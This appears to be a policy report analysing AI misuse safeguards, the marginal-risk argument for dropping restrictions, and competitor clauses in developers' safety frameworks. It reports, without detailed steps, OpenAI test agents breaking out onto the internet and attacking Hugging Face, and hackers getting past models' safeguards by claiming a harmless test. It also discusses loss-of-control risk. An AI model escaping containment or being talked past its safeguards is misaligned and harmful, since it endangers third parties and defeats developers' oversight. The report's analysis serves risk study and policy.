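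Usage figures from 2026 suggest that customers are less attached than the study implies. Taboga cites a paper covering May to September 2025, when closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic even though they cost several times as much as open models that performed about 90% as well. Less than a year later, closed models from the four leading American developers handled 23%. The two measures don't cover quite the same models, but that difference alone can't explain such a large gap. One startup, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

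According to Taboga, other customers are slow to switch models because they have built up conversation histories, connected the model to their own software, set permissions for coding agents and tuned their instructions to how one model behaves. They can still send an occasional blocked task to a second model, so high switching costs favour moving a few tasks over leaving.

None of these studies examined a change in safeguards, and a refusal affects customers differently from a price cut. Every customer notices a price, and a business can calculate what it would save by switching. Most customers never trigger a filter, but those who do may find the model useless for the one job they wanted it for. Even if customers are not very sensitive to price on average, a small group could still leave immediately over a new restriction.

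### Whether safeguards attract buyers

Customers pay for some kinds of trust. Banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies need a supplier that documents how it handles data, passes audits and accepts legal liability. A file of model weights does not come with a company that accepts liability, and Taboga argues that these customers' requirements protect the big American developers from open-weight rivals.

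But these assurances protect the customer, whereas a filter against bioweapons protects the public. The same distinction limited Tsoy's market incentive for safety. A hospital may insist that its supplier never leak patient records without caring whether the supplier stops someone else from culturing a virus. The two kinds of protection can also conflict. Retaining data helps Anthropic detect misuse, but it makes the product harder to buy for the medical, financial and legal firms that care most about assurances.

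Restrictions could still attract buyers indirectly. Customers can't inspect most of what a developer does, so they may treat visible caution about weapons as a sign of care with their own data. A developer whose model had helped with a massacre would also presumably lose customers who had nothing to do with it. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warns that failing to manage AI safety risks could hurt its brand and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, though prospectuses routinely include even remote risks. This is a reason to expect safeguards to prevent future losses, but not evidence that they win sales now.

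If buyers were willing to pay more for misuse filters, some would probably choose the more heavily filtered of two otherwise similar models. The reports on Fable 5 mention no customer who did this, only people who praised its ability and put up with its filters.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, was about contract terms, not whether customers leave a developer that restricts its model, though it is sometimes taken as evidence on that question. Anthropic objected to language that would have let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which limited the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors. In June the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, refused to lift the label, according to Fortune (2026), leaving the matter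 to a federal court.

Here a developer did lose a customer over limits on use. But the limits were terms in a contract with one identified buyer and didn't depend on a capability threshold. A more accurate filter or a vetting scheme would not have resolved the disagreement, because the department wanted permission for specific uses. The label also affected contractors who may have had no objection to Anthropic's terms, so their departure is not evidence of what they would have chosen.

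Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's business customers in April, so the dispute didn't lead to a wider loss of customers. A count of paying customers can't show whether some of them came because Anthropic had stood up to the Pentagon or simply because they liked its coding tool.

### Data that would isolate the effect

The relevant measure resembles the diversion ratio in economics, which describes where demand goes when a product's price or availability changes. For safeguards, it would be the share of blocked requests that the same customer then sends to another developer. OpenRouter may already be able to estimate this share, because it handles the same customer's requests to many models. It would need to check whether customers sent a similar request to another developer's model soon after a refusal. This would capture tasks that move, but not customers who leave months later.

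Anthropic could use its own records to estimate how much business a safeguard loses. The company loosened its biology filter in August, and it could compare how spending changed afterward among customers who ask a lot about biology and among similar customers who don't. If spending grew by 12% in the biology group and 9% in the other, the three-point difference would be an estimate of what the old filter had been costing. Anthropic would have to exclude the researchers who gained vetted access that month and account for Opus 5 having become the replacement model.

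An experiment would give cleaner evidence still. Anthropic could keep its filters fixed for plainly dangerous requests, since switching them off for some users would be irresponsible, and randomly vary how it treats customers' borderline requests. Some customers would get a refusal and others a routed answer, or some would get a stricter cut-off than others within the existing safety margin. Anthropic would then track their total spending long enough for contracts to come up for renewal. Price, outages and rival launches would affect both groups equally.

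Such a test should also establish why customers left, because the remedy for a drop in spending may depend on its cause. Better classifiers would help if customers left over false refusals, but not if they objected to data retention.

### The answer for each kind of customer

Ordinary consumers and office workers mostly stay, because they rarely trigger a filter against weapons or hacking and care more about price and quality. In Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026), a reviewer annoyed by Claude's refusals had already thought about moving to Gemini because it was better value. The refusal that most bothered the reviewer involved a short story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history. It came from the model's general caution and was unrelated to any dangerous capability, so a developer could fix it without weakening any restriction that its safety framework requires.

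Software companies constantly move work between AI suppliers, mainly to save money. Filters give them another reason to keep a second supplier, but there is little sign that filters alone make them close an account. The reason is stronger for companies whose code involves security, and they can send those tasks to an open-weight model and keep the rest with their current supplier.

Security professionals are the customers most likely to take blocked tasks elsewhere. Hugging Face did so within days, and others can do the same with capable open-weight models. A restricting developer that quickly vetted these professionals and gave them access would probably keep most of this work.

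The evidence on biologists and chemists consists of complaints. Many probably used another model for their professional questions in the summer of 2026, when Fable 5 was nearly useless to them. But OpenAI restricts biology too, and nobody seems to have shown how many researchers switched to an open-weight model and how many accepted the routed answer.

Companies with sensitive data had the strongest reason to avoid Fable 5, because of its data retention rule. They didn't have to leave Anthropic, since the rule then covered only its most capable models. Many could use Opus instead, at a lower price, and Anthropic kept part of the revenue.

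On this evidence, most of the market looks more like the column of the example in which customers stay than the one in which they switch. Blocked tasks could still lose a developer a small amount of money. Suppose Fable 5 brought in a tenth of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion, its filters affected 5% of that usage, and customers took half of the affected work elsewhere. Anthropic would lose about $160 million a year. Losing a very large customer could be far worse, since two customers provided around a fifth of Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Patience. If they are of similar size, losing either would cost about twenty times as much as the blocked tasks. A developer in this position therefore has more to fear from one big customer objecting to its safeguards than from thousands of complaints online.

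## Does a restriction still reduce risk when an unrestricted substitute exists?

Both legitimate customers and attackers can take a blocked task to another model. If every attacker did this and got equally good help, a restriction would protect nobody. Critics of restrictions argue that this is roughly what happens, and they are close to right about simple hacking tasks. For harder attacks, a restriction probably still prevents a good part of the harm. The critics' argument doesn't work at all for accidents or for AI systems that escape their developer's control.

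### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds compared with a stated baseline, which could be a world without modern AI or the riskiest models that people can already use. Absolute risk is the total expected harm. People who think a restriction is pointless usually take the models already available as their baseline and reason from three premises:

1. A rival's model has the same dangerous capability.
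2. The rival's model lacks comparable safeguards.
3. People whom the restriction blocks will move to the rival's model.

If all three are true, the restriction averts little harm, and so, the argument goes, its cost isn't justified.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) applies this reasoning to hacking. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking capabilities in benign hands, and agrees because open-weight models had caught up so much.

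Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the most careful case for thinking in terms of marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much risk open-weight models add to the risk from closed models and from older tools such as web search. In their six-step method, an analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that would exist without open-weight models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that the models add risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

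Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They claim only that none of the six had by itself shown an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong. For instance, a model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

They also applied the method to two threats. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open-weight models low, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable, because users had adapted open-weight image models to depict particular individuals, and the adapted models were much easier for a non-expert to use than Photoshop.

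The marginal-risk approach gets a lot right. How much danger a model adds depends on what people could do without it, and the approach requires analysts to name a threat instead of simply calling a model dangerous. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. As Williams and colleagues point out, catastrophes are too rare for anyone to reliably estimate the absolute risk from one model, but testers can compare two models. The comparison also has to include how well a closed model's safeguards work, since a filter that attackers can easily bypass prevents little harm even if no rival model exists.

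Kapoor and colleagues did not argue that a closed developer should drop its restrictions. Their low estimate of hacking risk assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. Both assumptions look much less reliable after 2026. Kapoor and colleagues also left out AI takeover and risks nobody has thought of yet, and they said their method couldn't settle by itself whether to release a model.

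### How much harm a restriction averts

The three premises fit into a short formula:

*harm averted = A × p × (1 − s × e)*

Here A is the number of times people would try to misuse the model if its developer didn't restrict it, and p is the chance that the model makes an attempt succeed. s is the share of blocked users who move to a rival's model, and e is the rival model's relative effectiveness. If the rival's model makes attempts succeed half as often, e is 0.5.

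In an invented example, 100 attackers each make one attempt using an unrestricted model, with a 2% chance of success, which leads to 2 successful attacks on average. The developer then restricts the model. Of the blocked attackers, 70 move to a rival model that is 80% as effective, and the other 30 give up. Those 70 each have a 1.6% chance of success, so the average falls to 1.12 successful attacks, and the restriction averts 0.88. If all 100 moved to an equally effective rival, the restriction would avert none.

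The table gives the expected number of attacks averted, out of 2, for other values.

| Share who move (s) | Rival 25% as effective | Rival 80% as effective | Rival equally effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.80 | 1.36 | 1.20 |
| 70% | 1.65 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0 |

The restriction becomes nearly useless only when s and e are both close to 1. If both are 0.9, it still averts 19% of the harm. The product of s and e is 1 in the weakest-link case and 0 when harms simply add up.

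Nobody has measured s, but tests of GLM-5.3 give a rough idea of e. Its count of complete exploits gives an e of about 0.9 compared with Mythos Preview. Irregular's multi-stage attacks suggest an e of about 0.26 compared with GPT-6 Astra, though the two models faced different sets. On these figures, even if every blocked attacker moved to GLM-5.3, restricting Mythos Preview would avert about 11% of the harm and restricting Astra about 74%. These percentages are only a guide to the size of the difference, because they are based on test scores and real attacks involve much besides the model.

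The value of e can also change very fast. In July 2026, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* quoted Drew Dennison, chief technology officer of the security firm Semgrep, as saying that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the following month.

For some tasks e is already above 1. Semgrep tested how well models find one common type of flaw, in which a program doesn't check whether users are allowed to see what they request. GLM-5.2 scored 39% and the best Claude model 37%, and GLM-5.2 cost about an eighth as much per flaw found. Dennison added that the software around a model made more difference in these tests than the choice of model, so an attacker with good tools can get more out of a weak model. Where an open-weight model is both better and cheaper, a sensible attacker would use it even if closed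 models were unrestricted. A closed developer that restricts the same task then has few attempts to block, so A is small as well.

The formula assumes that the restriction stops every attempt, but real filters miss some. If the filter stops 90% of attempts and the rest go ahead as before, the 0.88 falls to 0.79.

It also counts attacks without accounting for their severity. Suppose s × e is 0.95, so the restriction averts only 0.1 of the 2 attacks. If each attack is a fraud costing $50,000, the restriction saves $5,000, and hardly any safeguard would pay for itself. If each attack does $5 billion of damage, the restriction saves $500 million. A restriction that averts a small share of the harm can therefore still be well worth its cost to society, so the marginal-risk argument's conclusion doesn't follow without an estimate of the absolute risk.

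### Whether blocked attackers move

A developer that wants to rely on the argument first has to know what its rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can find this out reliably. Public claims may exaggerate a model's abilities, and rivals keep some safeguards secret. A developer that wants to save money also has a motive to think its rival careless. This problem is serious between closed developers but smaller with open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them.

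Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for misuse risk to stay the same when one developer lowers its safeguards to the level of an equally capable rival's. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The brief calls the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

Ignorance of unrestricted substitutes probably no longer stops professional hackers, since the press covered GLM-5.3 widely and Anthropic published a study of how well the model writes exploits. But an angry person with no technical background may know two or three chatbots by name and not know which open-weight model would answer a question about poisons. A refusal from a famous product could end that person's attempt, or at least delay it.

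Switching to an unrestricted substitute is easy for some people and hard for others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, concludes that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because running and adapting these models takes a lot of computing power and skill. But it also describes how one skilled team can strip out the safeguards and share the altered copy, which ordinary users can then run without doing the difficult work themselves.

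Professionals seem to choose models the way businesses do. The security firm Forescout tested 50 models in early 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that choosing a model by task difficulty and price was becoming a practical strategy for both attackers and defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the two most capable models. DeepSeek 3.2 could handle basic tasks and got through all the test tasks for less than $0.70.

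In a case from October 2026, hackers largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions across Latin America with help from models made by Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's AI company, according to Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. The hackers apparently got around some safeguards by convincing the models that they were in a harmless test.

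These hackers clearly knew about several models and could switch between them, as one would expect from the marginal-risk argument. But they had a capable open-weight model from Moonshot and still used one from Anthropic, a company that restricts hacking. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's model did some part of the job better or more conveniently, which would put e below 1 for that part. The case is equally a reason to be cautious about filters, since Anthropic's safeguards evidently didn't stop the hackers from getting useful help.

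The answer also depends on whether attackers gain from combining models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports an early experiment in which two models together succeeded 43% of the time at a task where neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. If combinations help, a second unrestricted model can let attackers do things they couldn't do with the first alone.

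In the invented example, suppose the 70 attackers who know about the rival would use both models if they could, and would then succeed 3% of the time. The other 30 would use only the first model and succeed 2% of the time. Without the restriction, we should expect 2.7 successful attacks. With it, the 70 can use only the rival, and the expected number falls to 1.12, so the restriction averts up to 1.58 attacks instead of 0.88. It would avert fewer in practice, because parts of an attack can look harmless on their own and a filter will let many of them through.

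### Accidents and loss of control

The marginal-risk argument applies only when someone wants to do harm and looks for a model that will help, which isn't the case in accidents. A user who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot didn't want it, and nobody switches from a careful chatbot to a careless one in order to be misled. Substitution (s) is therefore about zero, and a safeguard against accidents prevents nearly all of the harm it was built to prevent, whatever rivals do.

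Suppose two chatbots have 10 million users each, and a chatbot without safeguards seriously harms one user in 100,000 every year. If one company has no safeguards, 100 people are harmed each year, and the total rises to 200 if the other company drops its safeguards to match. Williams and colleagues make the same point about health advice and suicide, where the harm grows with the number of people who use an unsafe model. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety because a competitor had killed more passengers. The comparison fits accidents better than misuse, because people who intend harm may seek out the less safe product, while airline passengers do not.

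The risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it, grows with the number of models. Williams and colleagues suppose that one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event. Two such models would raise the chance to 1.99%, and ten would raise it to 9.6%. Escaped systems might also exchange code or make one another's behaviour worse.

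This arithmetic assumes that the models fail independently. A second model adds less risk if all developers use similar methods and their models share a flaw, or if the risk from each model is very high. If each model has an 80% chance of causing disaster, the total risk is 80% with one model, 96% with two and 99.2% with three. Each of the three developers could say that, given the other two, it had raised the risk by only 3.2 percentage points. That argument would excuse all three for a nearly certain disaster that they could have prevented together.

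Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights raises that risk more than selling access does. They may be right, but this compares two ways of releasing the same model, so it leaves open whether one more unsafe model adds to the danger. Z.ai, which publishes its models' weights, has an interest in the answer.

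The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a small real example. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* recounts that it began when OpenAI set about 1,200 of its own agents to work on a hacking benchmark and some of them broke out onto the internet. Nobody had asked for the attack, so there was no blocked user who might have switched to another model, and the existence of GLM-5.2 didn't make the attack any less harmful.

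Filters on customers wouldn't have prevented that attack either, because it happened during the developer's own tests. The case supports better containment and monitoring of the developer's own systems, and a rival's open-weight model is no excuse for neglecting them. But the danger of runaway agents doesn't justify every filter on customers.

### Defenders

A restriction could also do harm if it hinders the people who protect computer systems while attackers keep using open-weight models. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, calls this an "asymmetric disadvantage" and expects it to grow as open-weight models improve. He was commenting on Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 in July.

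Defenders can switch too, so the same formula applies to them. Suppose the filters that avert 0.88 attacks also block 50 pieces of defensive work, each of which had a 2% chance of preventing an attack. That work would have prevented one attack on average. If 40% of the defenders move to the open-weight model and it is 80% as effective, they still prevent 0.32 attacks. Blocking the work then allows 0.68 attacks, and the filters' net benefit falls to 0.20 attacks averted. If only 10% move, blocking the work allows 0.92 attacks, slightly more than the filters avert.

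The objection is therefore strongest when attackers switch models readily and defenders don't. For example, a bank's security team may need permission that a criminal doesn't need to use a Chinese model. Defenders also have reasons to prefer open-weight models. *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (Geo News, 2026) notes that Hugging Face kept the attacker's data and any stolen credentials in-house by running GLM-5.2 on its own systems. If open-weight models became perfect substitutes that everyone used, the filters would no longer harm defenders or stop attackers.

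The usual reply is that developers should vet defenders and give them fuller access. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told Reuters that the answer to the Hugging Face case was to control who gets which capabilities instead of refusing everybody. In the example, if vetting restored access for three-quarters of the defensive work, the filters' hindrance to defenders would add only 0.17 attacks, and the net benefit would be 0.71.

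Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, doesn't think this is enough. He said that during an attack, defenders need nearly the best tools "within hours or even minutes" and can't wait for a company to consider their application. He is right about emergencies, but a hospital or software company could get approval before one happens.

The October discoveries show vetted access working for those who have it. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that two groups found critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. The security firm Calif used OpenAI's models under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, and Google's Wiz used Google's own models. But volunteers did much of the work of repairing PHP, and a vetting scheme is likely to miss volunteers. Vetted access answers the objection for organisations that can plan ahead and prove who they are, but not for a small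 maintainer who discovers an intruder and needs help immediately.

### Evidence of harm from open-weight models

If unrestricted models were as dangerous as the restricting companies suggest, we might expect to see the damage by now, and we do for one kind of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues reported in 2024 that people had used open-weight models to make vast numbers of fake sexual images over the previous two years, and that several incidents had clearly harmed real people.

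For hacking, they knew of no case of criminals using an open-weight model to automate the search for software flaws. By the autumn of 2026, AI was clearly helping criminals. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* collects reports from what some security experts called Black October. One criminal used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and another automated attacks on hundreds of organisations with a tool called ARTEX. Google's researchers found that AI had doubled the monthly number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities during the year.

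So far, little of this damage can be attributed to open-weight models. Researchers found the PHP flaws with closed models from OpenAI and Google. *The Hackening* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Amazon reported attackers were already exploiting PHP on 17 October, four days before the public announcement. There seems to be no public account of which models, if any, those attackers used. The attacks in Latin America involved both open-weight and closed models.

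Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and favours open models, has argued that fears about open-weight models were exaggerated. His April essay, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, granted that an open-weight equivalent of Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares. In the autumn, he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". By then, GLM-5.3 was about as capable and its weights had been public for over a month, yet he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected such a release to cause more incidents but no sudden jump in danger.

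After the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (30 October) that he largely stands by his view but is nervous about it. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software, and thinks he should have given more credit to those in AI safety who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He still stresses the gap between an exploit and actual harm. To use the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, for example, a criminal would still have to set up a malicious website and get victims to visit it.

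Lambert offers good evidence against the most extreme predictions. If open-weight models had crippled power grids or hospitals across a country, everyone would know, whichever model was responsible. The evidence is much weaker against the claim that these models cause a good deal of ordinary crime, because companies often discover break-ins late and the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for only about two months by 30 October.

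Closed models are probably also overrepresented in public reports of misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their logs for misuse and report it, but open-weight developers have no such record, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge.

If Lambert is right, restricting Mythos averted little harm because there was little harm to avert. The marginal-risk argument allows that the harm may be enormous, but holds that attackers will cause it with another model. Lambert's claim is about A × p, and the marginal-risk argument is about s × e. A critic can make both claims, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

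Judging an April release by what happened in September is also difficult because GLM-5.3 arrived after software companies had spent months using Mythos Preview and similar models to find and repair flaws. Attackers with Mythos's weights in April would have faced software with more unrepaired flaws. The restriction that Lambert thinks was unnecessary may have caused some of the calm he observed.

### The value of delay

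When open-weight models trail by a few months, a restriction reduces risk in the meantime. Suppose that people attempt 100 attacks a month, that 70% of blocked attackers switch to the best open-weight model, and that this model is 20% as effective as the restricted one. The restriction then averts 1.72 of the 2 successful attacks expected each month. If a new open-weight model that is 90% as effective comes out after four months, the figure drops to 0.74. By then the restriction has averted about 6.9 attacks, and the new release doesn't undo that.

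Some attackers may wait, in which case part of the harm is only postponed. But defenders can also use those four months to fix flaws. If the fixes cut the chance of a successful attack from 2% to 1.5%, then 100 attempts with fully effective models lead to 1.5 successful attacks on average instead of 2. This reduction doesn't depend on which model the attacker uses, because switching to a rival's model avoids the filter but doesn't undo the fixes.

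How much this helps depends on how quickly flaws are fixed, and in 2026 fixes were often slow. In June, Anthropic's public record listed 1,596 vulnerabilities it had reported in 281 open-source projects, which had fixed 97 of them (6%), according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Maintainers had to check every report and separate the dangerous flaws from the trivial ones. Fixes seem to have sped up later, at least at large companies. In October, Microsoft released its largest ever update, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Claude's help.

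A repair also reveals the flaw to attackers. Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Anyone who is slow to install an update may therefore be in more danger after its release than before. Cloudflare's chief executive said that attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions when details of the PHP flaws leaked. The first fixes didn't cover older versions.

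The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that governments will spend their money and attention on keeping models away from bad actors and neglect the infrastructure those actors attack. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* argues more generally that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model. These are good reasons not to treat a restriction as a solution, but weaker reasons to drop it. The money Anthropic spends on filters would not otherwise have gone to a hospital's IT department, and the hospital is better off with four more months to prepare.

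A developer also cannot count on a long delay. Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and Z.ai published one in under five. A delay of that length is useful for repairing software, which can take days once somebody has found the flaw. It is less useful in biology, where companies and governments may need years to put in place defences such as vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Each month in which nobody has the capability may still be worth more in biology, because a single attack could kill so many people.

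### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The marginal-risk argument holds for routine hacking tasks that cheap open-weight models already do well. A closed developer that refuses to look for common flaws in source code mostly inconveniences its own customers. The argument also partly holds for fake sexual images, because the open-weight models that make them will stay in circulation whatever closed developers do. But a refusal in a popular app stops people who wouldn't bother to install anything else. AI as Normal Technology, which is otherwise skeptical of safeguards inside models, makes an exception for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, where the output itself is the harm.

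The argument is considerably weaker for the most advanced attacks. GLM-5.3 was a poor substitute for GPT-6 Astra for these, so restricting Astra still averts much of the harm until an open-weight model catches up. The argument is also weaker for attackers with little skill or patience, since a refusal is more likely to stop them. In biology, nobody outside the companies seems to know e or s well enough to say whether the argument holds. Given how bad a biological attack could be, that uncertainty is a reason to keep the restriction.

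The argument that a restriction doesn't reduce risk when an unrestricted substitute exists fails for accidents and loss of control, because the harm from one model doesn't replace the harm from another. It also fails when the only substitutes are closed models whose developers reason the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, could each cite the other's model as a reason to relax their own safeguards a little at a time.

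A developer that takes this argument seriously would apply it to one capability at a time. Anthropic's September change to Fable 5.1's filters came close to this, whatever the company's reasons. It lifted the restriction only on searching source code for flaws, which open-weight models could already do well. With GLM-5.3 available for download, the case for continuing to restrict exploit writing is weaker than it was in April. That case now depends mainly on what Fable 5.1 can do that GLM-5.3 can't, and on attackers who won't bother to switch models.

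## What do developers' policies allow when a rival does not restrict?

Some safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, a passage that makes a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's framework lets it weaken its safeguards if a rival has an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI meets several conditions. Anthropic's policy included a similar permission until the company rewrote it in February 2026. Anthropic now plans a modest set of safeguards whatever others do, and commits to stricter ones only if its rivals are careful too or it has a clear lead. No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. The bigger worry is that when developers base their safeguards on one another's, risk can rise a long way without any of them breaking a promise.

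### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework of 2023 had no competitor clause. OpenAI added one in April 2025 for cases where another frontier developer has a model with High or Critical capability, in hacking or biology for example, and lacks comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI and the full wording that Williams and colleagues quote, the company may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area if it:

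- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism when it came out (Fortune, 2025), although it had more conditions than any of the others that Williams and colleagues examined.

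The promise to stay more protective than the rival is very easy to keep when the rival publishes its weights. People can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3, so OpenAI could be more protective with one mediocre filter. The real constraint is then that OpenAI must judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise. Williams and colleagues point out that the frameworks don't specify how a company would reach that judgement, or how large an increase would count.

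The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework seems to be the latest full one, but it may be replaced. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach in a separate document for its legal duties. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach, according to Constantin (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its training practices as still in progress. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether the new version of the Preparedness Framework will keep the competitor clause.

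### Comparisons that decide whether a model is dangerous

OpenAI's clause applies to safeguards that its framework already requires. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make their comparisons earlier, when they decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The table gives the wording that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025, and the companies may have revised it since.

| Developer | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can change |
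|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security | How well it protects the weights from theft |
| Meta (February 2025) | A world without this particular model | Whether the model reaches the critical threshold |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
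| Amazon (February 2025) | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model reaches the threshold for weapons or hacking |

Meta's test could excuse the most. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe wouldn't happen without that model. Suppose two developers each have a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. An attacker could use either one, so neither is critical under this test. The first developer to reach that capability might have to restrict its model, but only until the other caught up. The but-for test in the asbestos case has the same flaw. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies its test.

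A comparison at the threshold is also harder for outsiders to notice. OpenAI has to announce when it lowers a safeguard, but a company that decides its model adds little to what people can already download isn't lowering a safeguard, so it has no change to announce.

Google DeepMind has narrowed its clause about what other developers do. In February 2025, it said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but still holds that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The remaining exception is easier to defend, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download.

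"Existing tools" in Amazon's policy could include other AI models, though the policy doesn't mention them. If so, a model could fall below Amazon's threshold only because a rival had already published a similar one.

### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had a very narrow exception under which the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would act only after consulting government authorities.

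In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this clause with a much broader one. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that the extra risk from its own models would be "small" in that case. If it did lower its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest in persuading the US government to regulate.

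Anthropic's rationale for loosening its restrictions changed in 2024. In 2023, it would have loosened them to help stop a dangerous rival. From 2024, it could loosen them because a dangerous rival had made them less useful, which is the marginal-risk argument. OpenAI later promised to stay more protective than the rival, but Anthropic's new clause did not include such a promise.

Few people seem to have noticed the clause, partly because it was in a footnote. Anthropic presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund write that many readers took the implied promise to pause as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

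### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic replaced the promise and the footnote in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July and apparently the latest version, keeps the same structure. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

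The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals lacked similar ones. It now starts from less demanding safeguards and commits to stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead.

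How much a rival's lack of restrictions matters depends on the threshold. For weapons that a person with basic scientific training could make, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, or stronger ones, whatever other developers do. It also expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet what it recommends for the whole industry in this area. Under the policy, a rival's decision to give away biological help would therefore not justify removing Anthropic's biology classifiers.

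The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is much wider for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic thinks any developer with such a model should be able to keep even well-resourced attackers from stealing the weights. This would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Anthropic also recommends controls that would work even against a company's own chief executive. Its own plan consists of ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and regular public reports.

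Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. An older version listed hacking under "active assessment", and Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped the references to it without explanation. Anthropic's limits on hacking with Mythos and Fable don't follow from any threshold in the policy, so it didn't need a competitor clause in September when it let the public use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws.

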